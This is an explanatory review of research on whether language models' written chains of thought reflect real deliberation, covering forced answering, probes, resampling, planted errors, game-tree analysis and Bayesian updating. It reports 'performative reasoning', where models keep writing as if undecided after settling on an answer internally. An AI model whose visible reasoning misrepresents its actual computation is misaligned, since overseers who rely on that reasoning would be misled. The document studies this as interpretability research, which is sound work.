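A chain of thought gives a model extra steps of computation, but a model can also write one even when it could answer without it. In an example from *MicroLens* (2026), Gemma 3 4B reasoned step by step before answering "Canberra". A technique for translating activations into words ranked "Canberra" first at the question mark, before the model had written any reasoning. A chain like this can contain options, doubts and second thoughts even though the answer was available from the start, so it shows deliberation only if the written comparison of options affects the output.

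### Ways to test a chain of thought

Suppose a model works out 17 × 24 by writing "17 × 20 is 340. 17 × 4 is 68. The total is 408. Wait, let me check that." In forced answering, researchers cut the text off after a chosen sentence, add words such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and see what the model writes next. If it gives 408 after the first sentence, it didn't need to write the second to get the answer. Repeating this at every sentence shows when the model can first give the answer.

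A probe can track a model's answer without interrupting the model. Researchers train the probe on activations from many partial chains of thought to predict the model's final answer. A sudden interruption can disrupt a small model, so the probe can detect an answer that the model fails to produce when cut off. But as the experiments on rhyme showed, a model may not use all the information that a probe can detect.

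Researchers can also change the written reasoning, for example by turning 340 into 350 or deleting the sentence, and let the model continue. If the answer changes, the model was relying on that sentence.

Resampling tests the effect of a sentence in the chain of thought without inserting text the model didn't write. Researchers keep everything up to that sentence, have the model write many continuations with and without it, and compare how often each answer comes up. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that one chain is never enough to show what caused an answer, because the model could have written many others. Using resampling, they found that some reasons a model gave for an action had little effect on whether it took that action.

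These tests can give different results for the same sentence. "17 × 20 is 340" would probably seem unimportant under resampling, because the model would nearly always write it or something equivalent. But changing the 340 to 350 might change the answer from 408 to 418.

### Easy questions and hard ones

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) compared what a model's text reveals about its answer with what its activations reveal. It tested two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion), on two sets of multiple-choice questions with four options each. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

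The researchers used forced answering and a probe that combines activations from all the tokens so far. On DeepSeek-R1's answers to the recall questions, this probe was right 88% of the time, averaged over the whole chain. A probe that looked at one token at a time was right 32% of the time, so the answer doesn't seem to be readable at every token. A probe trained on random labels scored 28%, which suggests that the successful probe was reading the answer from the activations rather than computing it.

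A third method used only the text. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each partial chain and either named the answer the reasoning seemed to lead to or reported that the text didn't yet favour one.

On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers often matched the final answer from the beginning, long before the text revealed it. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning, in which the model keeps writing as if undecided after it has become confident internally. On the science questions, all three methods gradually got better at predicting the final answer, at similar rates.

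To measure performativity, the researchers divided each chain into 20 equal parts and calculated how fast each method's accuracy rose. They then averaged the difference between the rates for the text-only method and for the probe or forced answers. A high score means that the text was catching up with an answer the model already had:

| Model and comparison | Recall questions | Science questions |
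|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, probe | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| DeepSeek-R1, forced answers | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, probe | 0.435 | 0.227 |
| GPT-OSS, forced answers | 0.334 | 0.185 |

The contrast is very clear for DeepSeek-R1 and much weaker for GPT-OSS, whose reasoning on science questions was still partly performative. The measure also compares only rates of improvement, so the score would be zero if the probe stayed ahead of the text by the same margin throughout. DeepSeek-R1's 0.012 therefore doesn't mean that it started the science questions with no information about the answer. At the start of its reasoning, the probe and the forced answer were both wrong only about 40% of the time.

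Two of DeepSeek-R1's responses illustrate the difference. The first answered a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe put the model's confidence in one option above 90% from the first step, and that confidence did not change while the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The second answered a question about what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe showed the model's confidence reaching 90% for an answer that was right for Python 2, but the written reasoning then brought up the difference between the versions. The text and the probe's reading switched to the correct answer at about the same time.

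Model size affected the results much as difficulty did. The researchers tested smaller models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. On the recall questions, the probe's accuracy at the start was near chance for the smallest model and highest for the full-sized R1. A question that is easy for a large model can be hard for a small one, which then needs its chain of thought more.

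Much of the written reasoning was unnecessary for getting the answer right. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95%, it kept 97% of its accuracy on the recall questions and used 68% fewer tokens. On the science questions, stopping it at 80% confidence also kept 97% of its accuracy and halved the number of tokens.

These results show when an answer becomes available, but not what caused it. *Drop the Act* (2026) treats whether a model keeps writing after its answer is recoverable as a separate question from whether the visible steps caused its internal computation. On the science questions, the written steps could in principle have been a record of progress the model was making anyway. Other experiments make this unlikely for problems with many dependent steps. As He and colleagues showed, a model's accuracy on the most serial problems depends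 entirely on what its chain contains.

### Does "wait" mean that the model is unsure?

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me reconsider". Boppana and colleagues tested whether these shifts reflect real uncertainty by counting three kinds: backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations. They compared the counts in chains where the probe's confidence never fell below 90% with those in all other chains. For DeepSeek-R1 on the recall questions, 215 of 522 chains were in the confident group.

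Turns were about twice as common when the model was less confident. The less confident chains had 0.045 turns per step, and the confident ones had 0.020. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 0.096 and 0.053. The researchers conclude that such turns occur almost exclusively in responses with large shifts in internal belief, but this is stronger than their counts support, because models still wrote a fair number of turns when they were confident.

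If a written reconsideration expresses a change of mind, it should occur near a shift in the probe's reading. Boppana and colleagues looked for shifts of at least 20 percentage points within ten steps of a reconsideration. On the recall questions, DeepSeek-R1 wrote reconsiderations about twice as often after a shift as at other times, which suggests that the change happened before the model wrote about it. This pattern disappeared on the science questions. In GPT-OSS, reconsiderations tended to come before shifts, as if writing the doubt helped to cause the change. The results also depended heavily on the window size and threshold, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the written reconsideration comes before or after the change.

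### When the answer settles

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced a model to answer after each sentence of its reasoning to find where it settled on its answer. They tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 4 on mathematics, logic puzzles and science questions. They kept only chains in which reasoning clearly helped, and dropped questions the model could answer correctly at once. Their results therefore apply to problems where one would most expect the chain to matter.

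Confidence usually rose in one jump. For gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics, the largest rise from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the next largest. The researchers call the sentence with the largest rise the commitment boundary. It came after 43 to 68% of the chain in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the task, but often after only 13 to 23% in Gemma 4. Much of the remaining text expressed doubt or rechecked the answer, but it had almost no effect on the answer the model gave when its reasoning was cut off.

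Before the boundary, many chains went through one or more confident guesses that the model later dropped. These chains were more than twice as long as the others, at 688 tokens compared with 306. Scalena and colleagues interpret the guesses as hypotheses that the model considered and revised. If they are right, the guesses are good evidence that the model weighs alternatives.

Some of the guesses may instead be intermediate results. A model cut off after "17 × 20 is 340" might answer 340 without having considered it as the final answer. The researchers found that separate chains for the same problem mostly produced the same guesses at similar points. Either rival hypotheses or the ordinary steps of a calculation could produce that pattern.

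They also changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains by up to five. When they altered 20% of the numbers up to the boundary, the model kept its answer in 61% of cases, compared with 95% when they altered 20% of the numbers after it. With half the numbers altered, the figures were 27% and 72%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because when only the later numbers were altered, the model could still read a correct copy of the reasoning that had led to the answer. Yet altering half of the later numbers still changed 28% of answers, so models do read the later text, at least when it contains errors.

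Written reasoning can be useful even when it leaves the answer unchanged. If an accountant adds up a column twice and gets the same total, the second addition was still useful because it could have caught a mistake in the first. Researchers can't use forced answering to distinguish an empty recheck from a real one that found no problem. To tell them apart, they have to introduce an error and see whether the model catches it.

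Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, did this with three small open models. They took chains that had led to a correct answer, changed one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The table gives the results for Google's Gemma 2 9B:

| Task | Accuracy without interference | Planted errors that led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
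| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The researchers had changed numbers in the mathematics problems and inserted false statements in the others, so the type of error might have explained the trend. To test this, they swapped the types. False statements misled the model in only 6.5% of the mathematics cases, while altered numbers misled it in 64.5% of cases on the puzzles' multi-step arithmetic, so difficulty clearly mattered more than the type of error.

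On school mathematics, the model rarely pointed out the planted error and usually went on to the right answer anyway, so the written step had almost no influence. The written steps had much more influence on harder tasks, but this only partly supports the view that models deliberate, because a model that carries a planted error into its answer is relying on its text without checking it. A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning carried fewer errors into its answers, so training on long chains may improve checking as well as lengthen the text.

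### Which sentences change the outcome?

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used resampling to find the sentences that matter most. For each sentence S in a chain, they had the model write 100 continuations that included S and 100 that started just before it. From the second group, they used only those whose replacement sentence had a different meaning. They then measured how far the two sets of answers differed:

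importance(S) = Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)]

The sum runs over all answers a. Here p(a) is the share of continuations that reach answer a when a different sentence replaces S, and q(a) is the share that reach it with S. The result is zero if S makes no difference.

The most important sentences usually set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work. Calculations scored lower, but they had the largest effects when the researchers used forced answering instead. This makes sense because a plan determines which calculations will follow, while a calculation supplies the number needed for an immediate answer.

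One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five base-16 digits, at four binary digits each, make 20. That is wrong because the leading 6 takes only three binary digits (110). In the thirteenth sentence, the model began to convert the number to decimal, and its chance of reaching the right answer rose sharply. Forced answering did not detect this change because the model had not yet done the conversion.

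The model then found that the number is 419,430 in decimal and has 19 binary digits. It noted the conflict with 20, rechecked both calculations, and explained that leading zeros don't count. Bogdan and colleagues also blocked later tokens from attending to particular sentences. Blocking attention to the sentence in which the model decided to recheck 20 had an unusually strong effect on the later sentences that noted the conflict and explained it.

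This is among the best examples of deliberation in a language model, because the model compared two candidate answers and its choice depended on the comparison. But the main study covered only 20 reasoning chains on ten mathematics problems, all from a 14-billion-parameter model. The researchers chose problems that this model solved 25 to 75% of the time, where a single sentence can change the result the most.

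Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, applied a similar method to many more chains, using Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They defined a step's advantage as

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where V is the chance of reaching a particular answer from the text s, and Q is the chance after adding the step a. They estimated these chances from 50 continuations at every step. Steps that changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points were fairly rare, but hard competition problems almost always had at least one, while easier problems often had none.

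Important steps can be hard to recognise. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup and should check again, but this had no effect. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, which led it to find a wrong sign and raised the chance of its final answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models that tried to identify the important steps from the written reasoning did better than a simple baseline but missed many of them.

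*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) also found that only a small share of steps affects the answer, and that these are often mixed in with steps that don't affect it. A single boundary may therefore not separate useful reasoning from the rest.

A model that is very likely to reach the right answer from the first step of its response can still need every line of the reasoning that follows. When Du and colleagues switched on the 1.7-billion-parameter model's long reasoning, the share of responses with a high chance of success at the first step rose from 24% to 61%. They conclude that more problems are effectively solved before the response begins. This seems too strong, because these chances come from continuations in which the model goes on reasoning. Similarly, a person with pencil and paper will almost certainly get a long multiplication right, but doesn't know the answer before starting.

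### Forks at a single word

Units smaller than a sentence can also decide an answer. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) resampled at every token, and wherever another token had a probability of at least 5%, they inserted it and had the model write 30 continuations. This took about a million tokens per response. Bogdan and Macar preferred sentences partly because a chain has 10 to 30 times fewer sentences than tokens.

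The model was OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which was already old at the time and had no training in long reasoning. In one response, the most likely final answer was at first the actress Robin Tunney, which was correct. When the model had to name an actress born on a certain date, it wrote "Mia Sara". The probability of the correct answer then fell sharply, and the rest of the response supported the wrong name. In another response, the model wrote an equation whose solution was 8.9 but gave the result as 9.8. At that point, "9" had a probability of 54% and "8" had 29%.

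These sudden changes were much more common on some tasks than on others. The researchers found at least one in 63% of responses to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, 43% of answers to general knowledge questions, and 7% of short stories. Some occurred at trivial tokens. In a math word problem, the likely answer changed from $3,528 to $504 depending on how the model opened a remark in brackets.

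Bigelow and colleagues suggest that people usually have some plan before they speak, while language models may decide what to say as they go. Someone who says "hole" instead of "hotel" by mistake will correct it, but a model may continue with a story about a hole. The evidence on planned rhymes shows that this can't be true of every model and every task. But the suggestion does identify a way for text to determine an answer without deliberation. The sampler may happen to pick "Mia", and the model may then defend that choice without having weighed the alternatives.

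Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found in a follow-up, *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, that the more uncertain a model was at a given token, the more easily they could steer it by changing its activations. This suggests that the activations reflect how open the outcome still is, but it doesn't show that the model compares the possible outcomes.

### Looking ahead in four-in-a-row

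Board games are a good test of written deliberation because playing well requires weighing each move by its consequences. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 language models play four-in-a-row against each other. Players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. The researchers chose this game because models have probably seen far less of it in training than of chess.

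The analysis was limited to the 14 models whose full reasoning was available, which left 9,696 chains from 1,092 games. For each chain, GPT-5 arranged every move the model had considered into a tree. The first level holds the model's own candidate moves, the next holds the opponent's possible replies, and so on. On 140 chains that a person also transcribed, GPT-5's trees had an average similarity of 0.956 to the human versions, where 1 means identical.

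The models looked an average of 1.78 moves ahead, counting each player's turn as one move. Earlier research estimated that people look 4 to 6 moves ahead, with better players looking further. The human estimate came from fitting a mathematical model to people's moves, not from what they wrote down, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

Language models that considered more candidate first moves (greater breadth) won more games, while depth did not improve the prediction of win rate once the researchers accounted for breadth. This comparison had only 14 data points, and breadth and depth tended to rise together, so depth may still have helped modestly. GPT-OSS-120B provides a cleaner comparison because it played at both medium and high reasoning effort with the same weights. At high effort, it considered more moves and won more often. More reasoning therefore improved its play, although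 the extra text may also have helped in other ways, such as reading the board correctly.

### Two rules for choosing a move

Chen and colleagues then asked how the moves in a tree affected the model's choice. They scored each position with a formula that counts lines of two, three or four pieces and favours the centre of the board. They compared two main rules for using these scores. The full-tree rule assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the player:

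V(s) = the position's own score, if the tree goes no further
V(s) = the highest V among the next positions, if it is the player's turn
V(s) = the lowest V among the next positions, if it is the opponent's turn

The myopic rule uses only the score right after the player's own move and ignores everything deeper. In a small invented tree with two candidate moves and two replies to each, the rules disagree:

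| Candidate | Score right after the move | Scores after the two replies | Myopic value | Full-tree value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 and −4 | 5 | −4 |
| B | 3 | 4 and 2 | 3 | 2 |

The myopic rule selects A because 5 is more than 3. The full-tree rule selects B because the opponent would respond to A with the move that leads to −4. A player who writes out that move and still chooses A has seen the danger but not acted on it.

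The myopic rule predicted the choices of all 13 models that had enough data better than the full-tree rule did. When only one of the rules predicted the move correctly, it was the myopic rule in 1,236 cases and the full-tree rule in 512. A third rule mixed the two, with a weight γ between 0 (myopic) and 1 (full tree):

V(s) = (1 − γ) × the position's own score + γ × the best or worst value among the next positions

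The best-fitting γ was close to zero for every model. With a more general scoring formula, it was still zero for ten models, but 0.21 for GPT-OSS at high effort, 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.44 for GPT-OSS at medium effort. In the small tree, A is worth 5 − 9γ and B is worth 3 − γ, so B is worth more once γ exceeds 0.25. At these estimates, only GPT-OSS at medium effort would choose B and avoid the trap.

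This comparison may be biased. Models wrote down the opponent's replies for only a minority of their candidate moves. The 140 chains that a person checked contained about 800 candidate first moves and 190 replies. Considering a good reply usually lowers a move's value, so if a model examines its favourite move most closely, the full-tree rule will lower that move's score but not the scores of moves with no written replies. The scoring formula adjusts for whose turn it is, which may correct some of this bias, but probably not all.

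### Removing parts of the reasoning

Chen and colleagues also edited the chains of three models and had each model choose again. Removing only the closing paragraphs, where the model announced its decision, changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns. The researchers then also removed everything about one candidate move:

| Text removed, besides the closing decision | Share of turns in which the move changed, for the three models |
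|---|---|
| All discussion of the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| All discussion of the most-discussed rejected move | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Discussion of the chosen move, except paragraphs that mention only the player's own first moves | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
| The same, but also keeping paragraphs that mention only the opponent's replies | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |

The written analysis clearly affects the choice, although in 40 to 68% of turns the model picked the same move without the text about that move. Chen and colleagues conclude that deeper analysis has a negligible effect, because the paragraphs about first moves alone restored nearly every choice.

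That conclusion goes somewhat further than the experiment allows. A paragraph such as "So this move looks strong" mentions only a first move, but it may summarise several paragraphs of deeper analysis, in which case restoring it gives the model the result of that analysis without the analysis itself. A stricter test would change the deeper analysis, for instance by inserting a winning reply for the opponent, and then let the model write its own verdict. The overall finding may well be right, because the poor fit of the full-tree rule is separate evidence against foresight.

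### Does deliberation appear where it is needed?

This evidence may mean that models deliberate when a problem requires it and otherwise write out a routine. DeepSeek-R1's text kept pace with its internal estimate on hard science questions but not on recall questions. Planted errors had more effect on harder tasks, and important steps were more common in competition problems. Scalena and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered more than difficulty, but they excluded questions that the models could answer at once, which removed most of the easy cases.

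Difficulty alone doesn't make reasoning useful, however. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes a model that forecasts real events. On 67% of questions, the model gave the same answer when forced to respond immediately as it did after reasoning, and reasoning raised its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. Reasoning mostly made it more confident in its leading candidate. Forecasting is hard largely because information is missing, and a model can't produce that information by writing more. A chain of thought should matter most when the problem contains everything needed but the model can't combine it in one pass.

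A more sceptical reading is that models compare several first options and write enough about what follows that this looks like foresight. The four-in-a-row study supports this reading for games. Comparing candidate moves and choosing the one that looks best is still deliberation as defined here, and removing the text about the chosen move often changed the choice. But the models did not use later consequences to revise their first impression. The binary-digits example shows that a model can revise its first answer when a calculation contradicts it, so this weakness may be specific to problems that require tracking many branches.

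The two readings are therefore compatible. In mathematics, a conflict between two results appears in the text, where the model can read it and respond. In a game, the model has to trace a bad outcome back through several moves to the one that allowed it, without mixing up that line of play with others. Chen and colleagues suggest that models may be poor at this, or may have learned that their predictions of distant positions are unreliable, in which case ignoring them would be sensible.

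Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models released before 2026. Many of the strongest models provide only summaries of their reasoning, so Chen and colleagues had to leave out 13 of the 27 models in their tournament, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Gemma 4, from 2026, settled on its answers earlier than the older models that Scalena and colleagues tested, but one model doesn't establish a trend. Researchers would need access to the full reasoning and activations of the strongest 2026 models to find out whether they differ from older ones.

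## Do models keep and revise probability estimates over a long interaction?

The models that played four-in-a-row were shown the whole board, but in a negotiation, a diagnosis or a card game, important facts are hidden and evidence arrives gradually. To predict well in these settings, a model must revise its estimate by the right amount when evidence arrives and keep it steady when none does. Small transformers trained on simple hidden processes come close to this, but large models do it much less reliably in long games and conversations.

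### Two tests of an estimate

Suppose a player faces an opponent who is one of two types. Type 1 plays action A with probability 0.8 and action B otherwise. Type 2 plays A with probability 0.4. The player starts with a probability of 0.6 that the opponent is type 1, then sees A. By Bayes' rule, the probability rises to

0.6 × 0.8 / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.75

Researchers often measure such changes in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), because Bayes' rule then becomes addition. Here the log-odds rise from 0.405 to 1.099, a change of 0.693, which is the logarithm of 0.8 / 0.4. The correct change therefore depends only on how likely each type was to play A, not on the player's starting estimate. A model that updates at half strength would add 0.347 and reach a probability of 0.68.

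A test of updating can compare each change in a model's log-odds with the correct change. Correlation alone isn't enough. If a model always makes half the correct change, its changes still correlate perfectly with the correct ones, but the slope of the line relating them is 0.5 instead of 1.

The other test needs no outside standard. It checks whether the current estimate equals the average of the possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities. This is called the martingale property, and it should hold because a player who expects to believe 0.7 after the next move already has reason to believe 0.7 now. If the opponent plays B, the probability of type 1 should fall to one third. Before the move, the player expects A with probability 0.64 and B with probability 0.36, so the average is 0.64 × 0.75 + 0.36 × 1/3 = 0.6, which matches the current estimate.

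| Probability of type 1 | Bayes' rule | Half-strength updating | No updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| After A | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| After B | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Average over both | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

As the last row shows, the martingale test detects estimates that drift in a predictable direction but not estimates that respond too weakly to evidence, so a model whose estimates stay the same whatever the evidence passes perfectly.

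### Playing against a hidden opponent

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had three open models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b) play games in which something important is hidden. In the matrix games, two players repeatedly choose A or B at the same time, and a table gives their points for each combination. The opponent follows a fixed strategy that the model has to infer. The poker game has three players, 20 numbered cards and up to three rounds of betting. In The Chameleon, four players each give a one-word clue to a secret word, but one of them, the chameleon, doesn't know the word and has to bluff.

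The researchers asked the models for five hidden facts and also tried to read those facts from the activations at the last token before the model chose an action. They trained linear probes for four of the facts: the opponent's strategy, the equilibrium strategies of a matrix game, an opponent's card and the chameleon's identity. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers for all four. For the fifth fact, the secret word, the researchers had no trained probe and compared the activations with the model's vector for each candidate word. This method was less accurate than the models' answers.

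These results suggest that models contain better estimates than they state. But the comparison somewhat favours the probes, because the researchers fitted them to thousands of games with known answers, while the models had no practice at answering the questions.

Both kinds of estimate got worse when the inference took more steps. When the prompt stated how often each type plays A, as in the example above, the larger models' accuracy was over 75%. It fell below 65% when each type had one strategy for "red" rounds and another for "blue" ones. When the prompt gave only each type's payoffs and the model had to derive the strategies, accuracy was sometimes close to the 50% expected from guessing.

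To test updating, Sobotka and colleagues used the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, which Imran and colleagues had introduced in 2025 for the probabilities of output tokens. For each round t, they calculated the change in the model's estimate and the change that Bayes' rule requires:

observed change = log [b_t(1) / b_t(2)] − log [b_{t−1}(1) / b_{t−1}(2)]

required change = log [π₁(a) / π₂(a)]

Here b is the estimated probability of each type, and π₁(a) and π₂(a) are the probabilities that types 1 and 2 play a, the action the opponent just chose. The coefficient is the correlation between the two changes across many games. In poker and The Chameleon, no table gives the probability of a bet or a clue, so the researchers asked the model playing the opponent how likely it would be to make that bet with each possible card, and did the same for clues.

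In the first rounds, the estimates decoded from activations changed much more coherently than the stated ones. Llama's updates in the matrix games were also about the right size, with a slope near 1. Coherence then declined for both kinds of estimate. For the decoded ones, it fell below half its initial value by round 10 in the matrix games and by turn 3 in the other two games. The slope also fell, so the models increasingly under-reacted to new evidence. The same decline appeared in versions that recast the matrix game as a business decision and The Chameleon as a hunt for a corporate spy.

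The decline may look worse than it is because log-odds magnify small differences near certainty. Moving from 0.977 to 0.988 counts as much as moving from 0.6 to 0.75, although it rarely affects what to do next. After ten rounds against the type 1 opponent in the example, a Bayesian observer would typically be near 0.977. A model that stayed there would score badly on each new action even though its estimate remained nearly right. This can't explain the whole decline, especially in games with only a few turns, but it makes the later figures for matrix games harder to interpret.

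### Could the probe be doing the inference?

The main objection to treating decoded estimates as the model's own is that the probe might be producing them. A probe is a trained predictor, and the activations contain a record of the game, so the probe might infer the opponent's type from that record even if the model has no estimate of it.

Sobotka and colleagues tested this possibility by training the same kind of linear predictor on the raw information in the prompt: the past actions and payoffs, the payoff table, the round number and, where relevant, the details of the two types. This predictor estimated the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did. The strategy is roughly the share of rounds in which the opponent has played A, which a linear predictor can easily calculate, so the probe's success at estimating it shows little about the model.

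The raw-input predictor did no better than chance on the opponent's type and the equilibrium strategies, while the probe did much better. A linear predictor gives each item in the record a fixed weight, but seeing A is evidence for type 1 only in games where type 1 plays A more often than type 2 does. The network must therefore have combined the actions with the stated strategies before the probe read the result.

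This only partly answers the objection. The comparison covers only Llama in matrix games, not the poker and Chameleon estimates. The raw-input predictor is also too weak for a fair comparison. A large network mixes its inputs in many nonlinear ways, and a probe can sometimes compute the right answer from those mixtures even if the network never does. Networks with random weights produce such mixtures too, so applying the same probe to an untrained copy of Llama would be a stronger control.

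The researchers also measured how easily a probe could learn the opponent's type from each layer's activations. The early layers were no help. The most useful were layer 40 in Llama and layer 50 in Qwen, which reduced the information needed to specify the type by almost half. The benefit was much smaller in gpt-oss. This suggests that the networks compute the estimate over many layers, although the earliest layers may have been no help only because attention had not yet brought the record of the game to the last token.

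### From estimate to action

An estimate contributes to deliberation only if it affects what the model does. Suppose that in the example, action A earns 9 points if the opponent plays A and 2 if it plays B, while action B always earns 5. If type 1 has a probability of 0.75, the opponent will play A next with probability 0.70. Playing A then earns 0.70 × 9 + 0.30 × 2 = 6.9 points on average, compared with 5 for B, so A is the better choice, called the best response in game theory.

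For matrix games only, Sobotka and colleagues calculated the best response to the estimate they had decoded from each model and compared its expected payoff with that of the model's own choice. The best response would have earned more in about 95% of games. For Llama, it would have achieved 96.2% of the improvement available to a player who knew the opponent's exact strategy. Llama's own play achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over random choice.

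The 95% includes small improvements, and a model that gives any probability to the worse action loses a little on average. But the researchers reached the same conclusion when they assumed the model always took its most likely action. The best response can also stay the same when the estimate is somewhat wrong. In the example, A remains the better choice as long as the opponent plays it more than 43% of the time, so the half-strength updater would also choose correctly. The models therefore had information easily good enough for these choices, but often chose badly.

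Part of the reason was that Llama favored the letter A. It often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the best response, but when B was best, B's probability was much lower and varied widely. Llama still favored A when the researchers listed B first, so the preference did not come from the order of the options.

To test whether the decoded estimates affect actions, the researchers pushed the activations along the direction that each probe had learned. They checked whether the model's choices moved closer to those it made when the corresponding fact was true. This happened in around 70% of trials in the matrix games, compared with 50% by chance, and in about half for gpt-oss in poker. The results for the secret word were also at chance, but the researchers had no trained direction to use there.

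Steering thus has a real but weak effect on the models' actions. Either the models make poor use of a good estimate, or their actions depend mostly on information that the probe doesn't capture. One result favours the second explanation. When the prompt gave only each type's payoffs, Llama chose the best response 94% of the time, even though the opponent's type was hardest to decode in that version. Llama may have chosen directly from the opponent's past actions and the payoff table, without estimating the type.

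Writing the decoded estimate into the prompt changed the models' choices more than leaving it in the activations did. It also reduced their preference for the letter A, but did not consistently increase the points they earned.

Newer models act more consistently on the estimates they state. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, following its own stated estimate would have raised the payoff in only 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of games with three. This fits Smolin and Wilder's finding that capable models mostly choose in line with the probabilities they state.

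### Updates that are too large

Updating can also go wrong in ways other than under-reaction. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) adapts a 1960s psychology experiment in which people see coloured chips drawn from one of two bags and estimate which bag they came from. The original researchers found that people change their estimates too little, which they called conservatism. BayesBench tests seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on four tasks.

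In the simplest task, a model sees 100 flips of a coin with an unknown bias and predicts each next flip. If every bias is equally likely at first, the correct probability of heads is

(1 + number of heads) / (2 + number of flips)

After three heads in four flips, for example, the estimate should be 4/6, or about 0.67. The models' estimates usually moved in the right direction, but small models often stayed too close to 0.5, and larger ones frequently moved too far towards 0 or 1. Each question included the totals so far, so forgetting earlier flips can't explain these errors.

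The prompt's wording may explain some of the overshooting. The researchers told the model to "Predict the next flip" and answer with one letter, then used the probability of each letter as the model's estimate. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, guessing heads every time gives the most correct guesses. A model trained to give correct answers may therefore assign the letter for heads a probability close to 1 even if it estimates the bias at 0.75. Asking for the coin's bias directly would separate this guessing strategy from an overestimate of the bias.

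The second task has a hidden fact that matters only because it helps predict something else. The model reads 50 ratings by one person, with film titles and genres replaced by labels. It has to work out which of four types of viewer the person is, then predict that person's rating of another film. Samanta and colleagues measured how far the model's probabilities were from the Bayesian ones, on a scale where 0 means identical and 100 means no overlap:

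| Model | Distance for viewer type | Distance for the next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Llama 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |

The largest models were best at identifying the type, but their rating probabilities were further from the Bayesian ones than the smallest models' were. The Bayesian calculation used the full spread of each type's ratings, while the models saw only averages. This may explain part of the gap, but not why it grew with model size. Larger models may again have put most of their probability on a single best guess. Telling models which type they had inferred modestly improved the accuracy of some models' rating predictions.

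The same problem appeared in medical triage, where a simulated patient described symptoms accurately, exaggerated them, played them down, or insisted on a self-diagnosis. By the middle of the conversation, the strongest models gave a probability of about 0.80 to the patient's true reporting style, but their errors in judging urgency stayed about the same as the patient reported more symptoms. Even with accurate patients, models classed between 54% and 95% of "urgent" cases as emergencies, depending on the model.

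### Drift without new evidence

An estimate should also not change when there is nothing to learn. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) introduced the martingale test for language models in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They found violations on artificial tasks, such as continuing random sequences, and concluded that language models are not Bayesian in general.

*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions, because generating random numbers is an unusual use of a language model. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-3-7B each answered the same question many times in a row, with all their earlier answers visible. A model's own answers contain no new information about the question, so the average probability of each option should stay the same throughout the series.

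Llama's average probabilities on a question from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, shifted markedly over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The shift almost disappeared when Kim and colleagues began the series with five answers they had collected by asking the question separately. They interpret the settled probabilities as a coherent belief that the model does not reach immediately.

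The accuracy results count against that interpretation. When asked normally, Llama answered 78.0% of the CommonsenseQA questions correctly. In the long series without starting answers, its accuracy was 50.0%, so the probabilities had settled on something worse than the model's ordinary first answer. Five starting answers brought accuracy back to 78.0%. Copying could also produce stable averages, since a model that repeated its earlier answers in proportion to how often each had occurred would pass the martingale test without considering the question.

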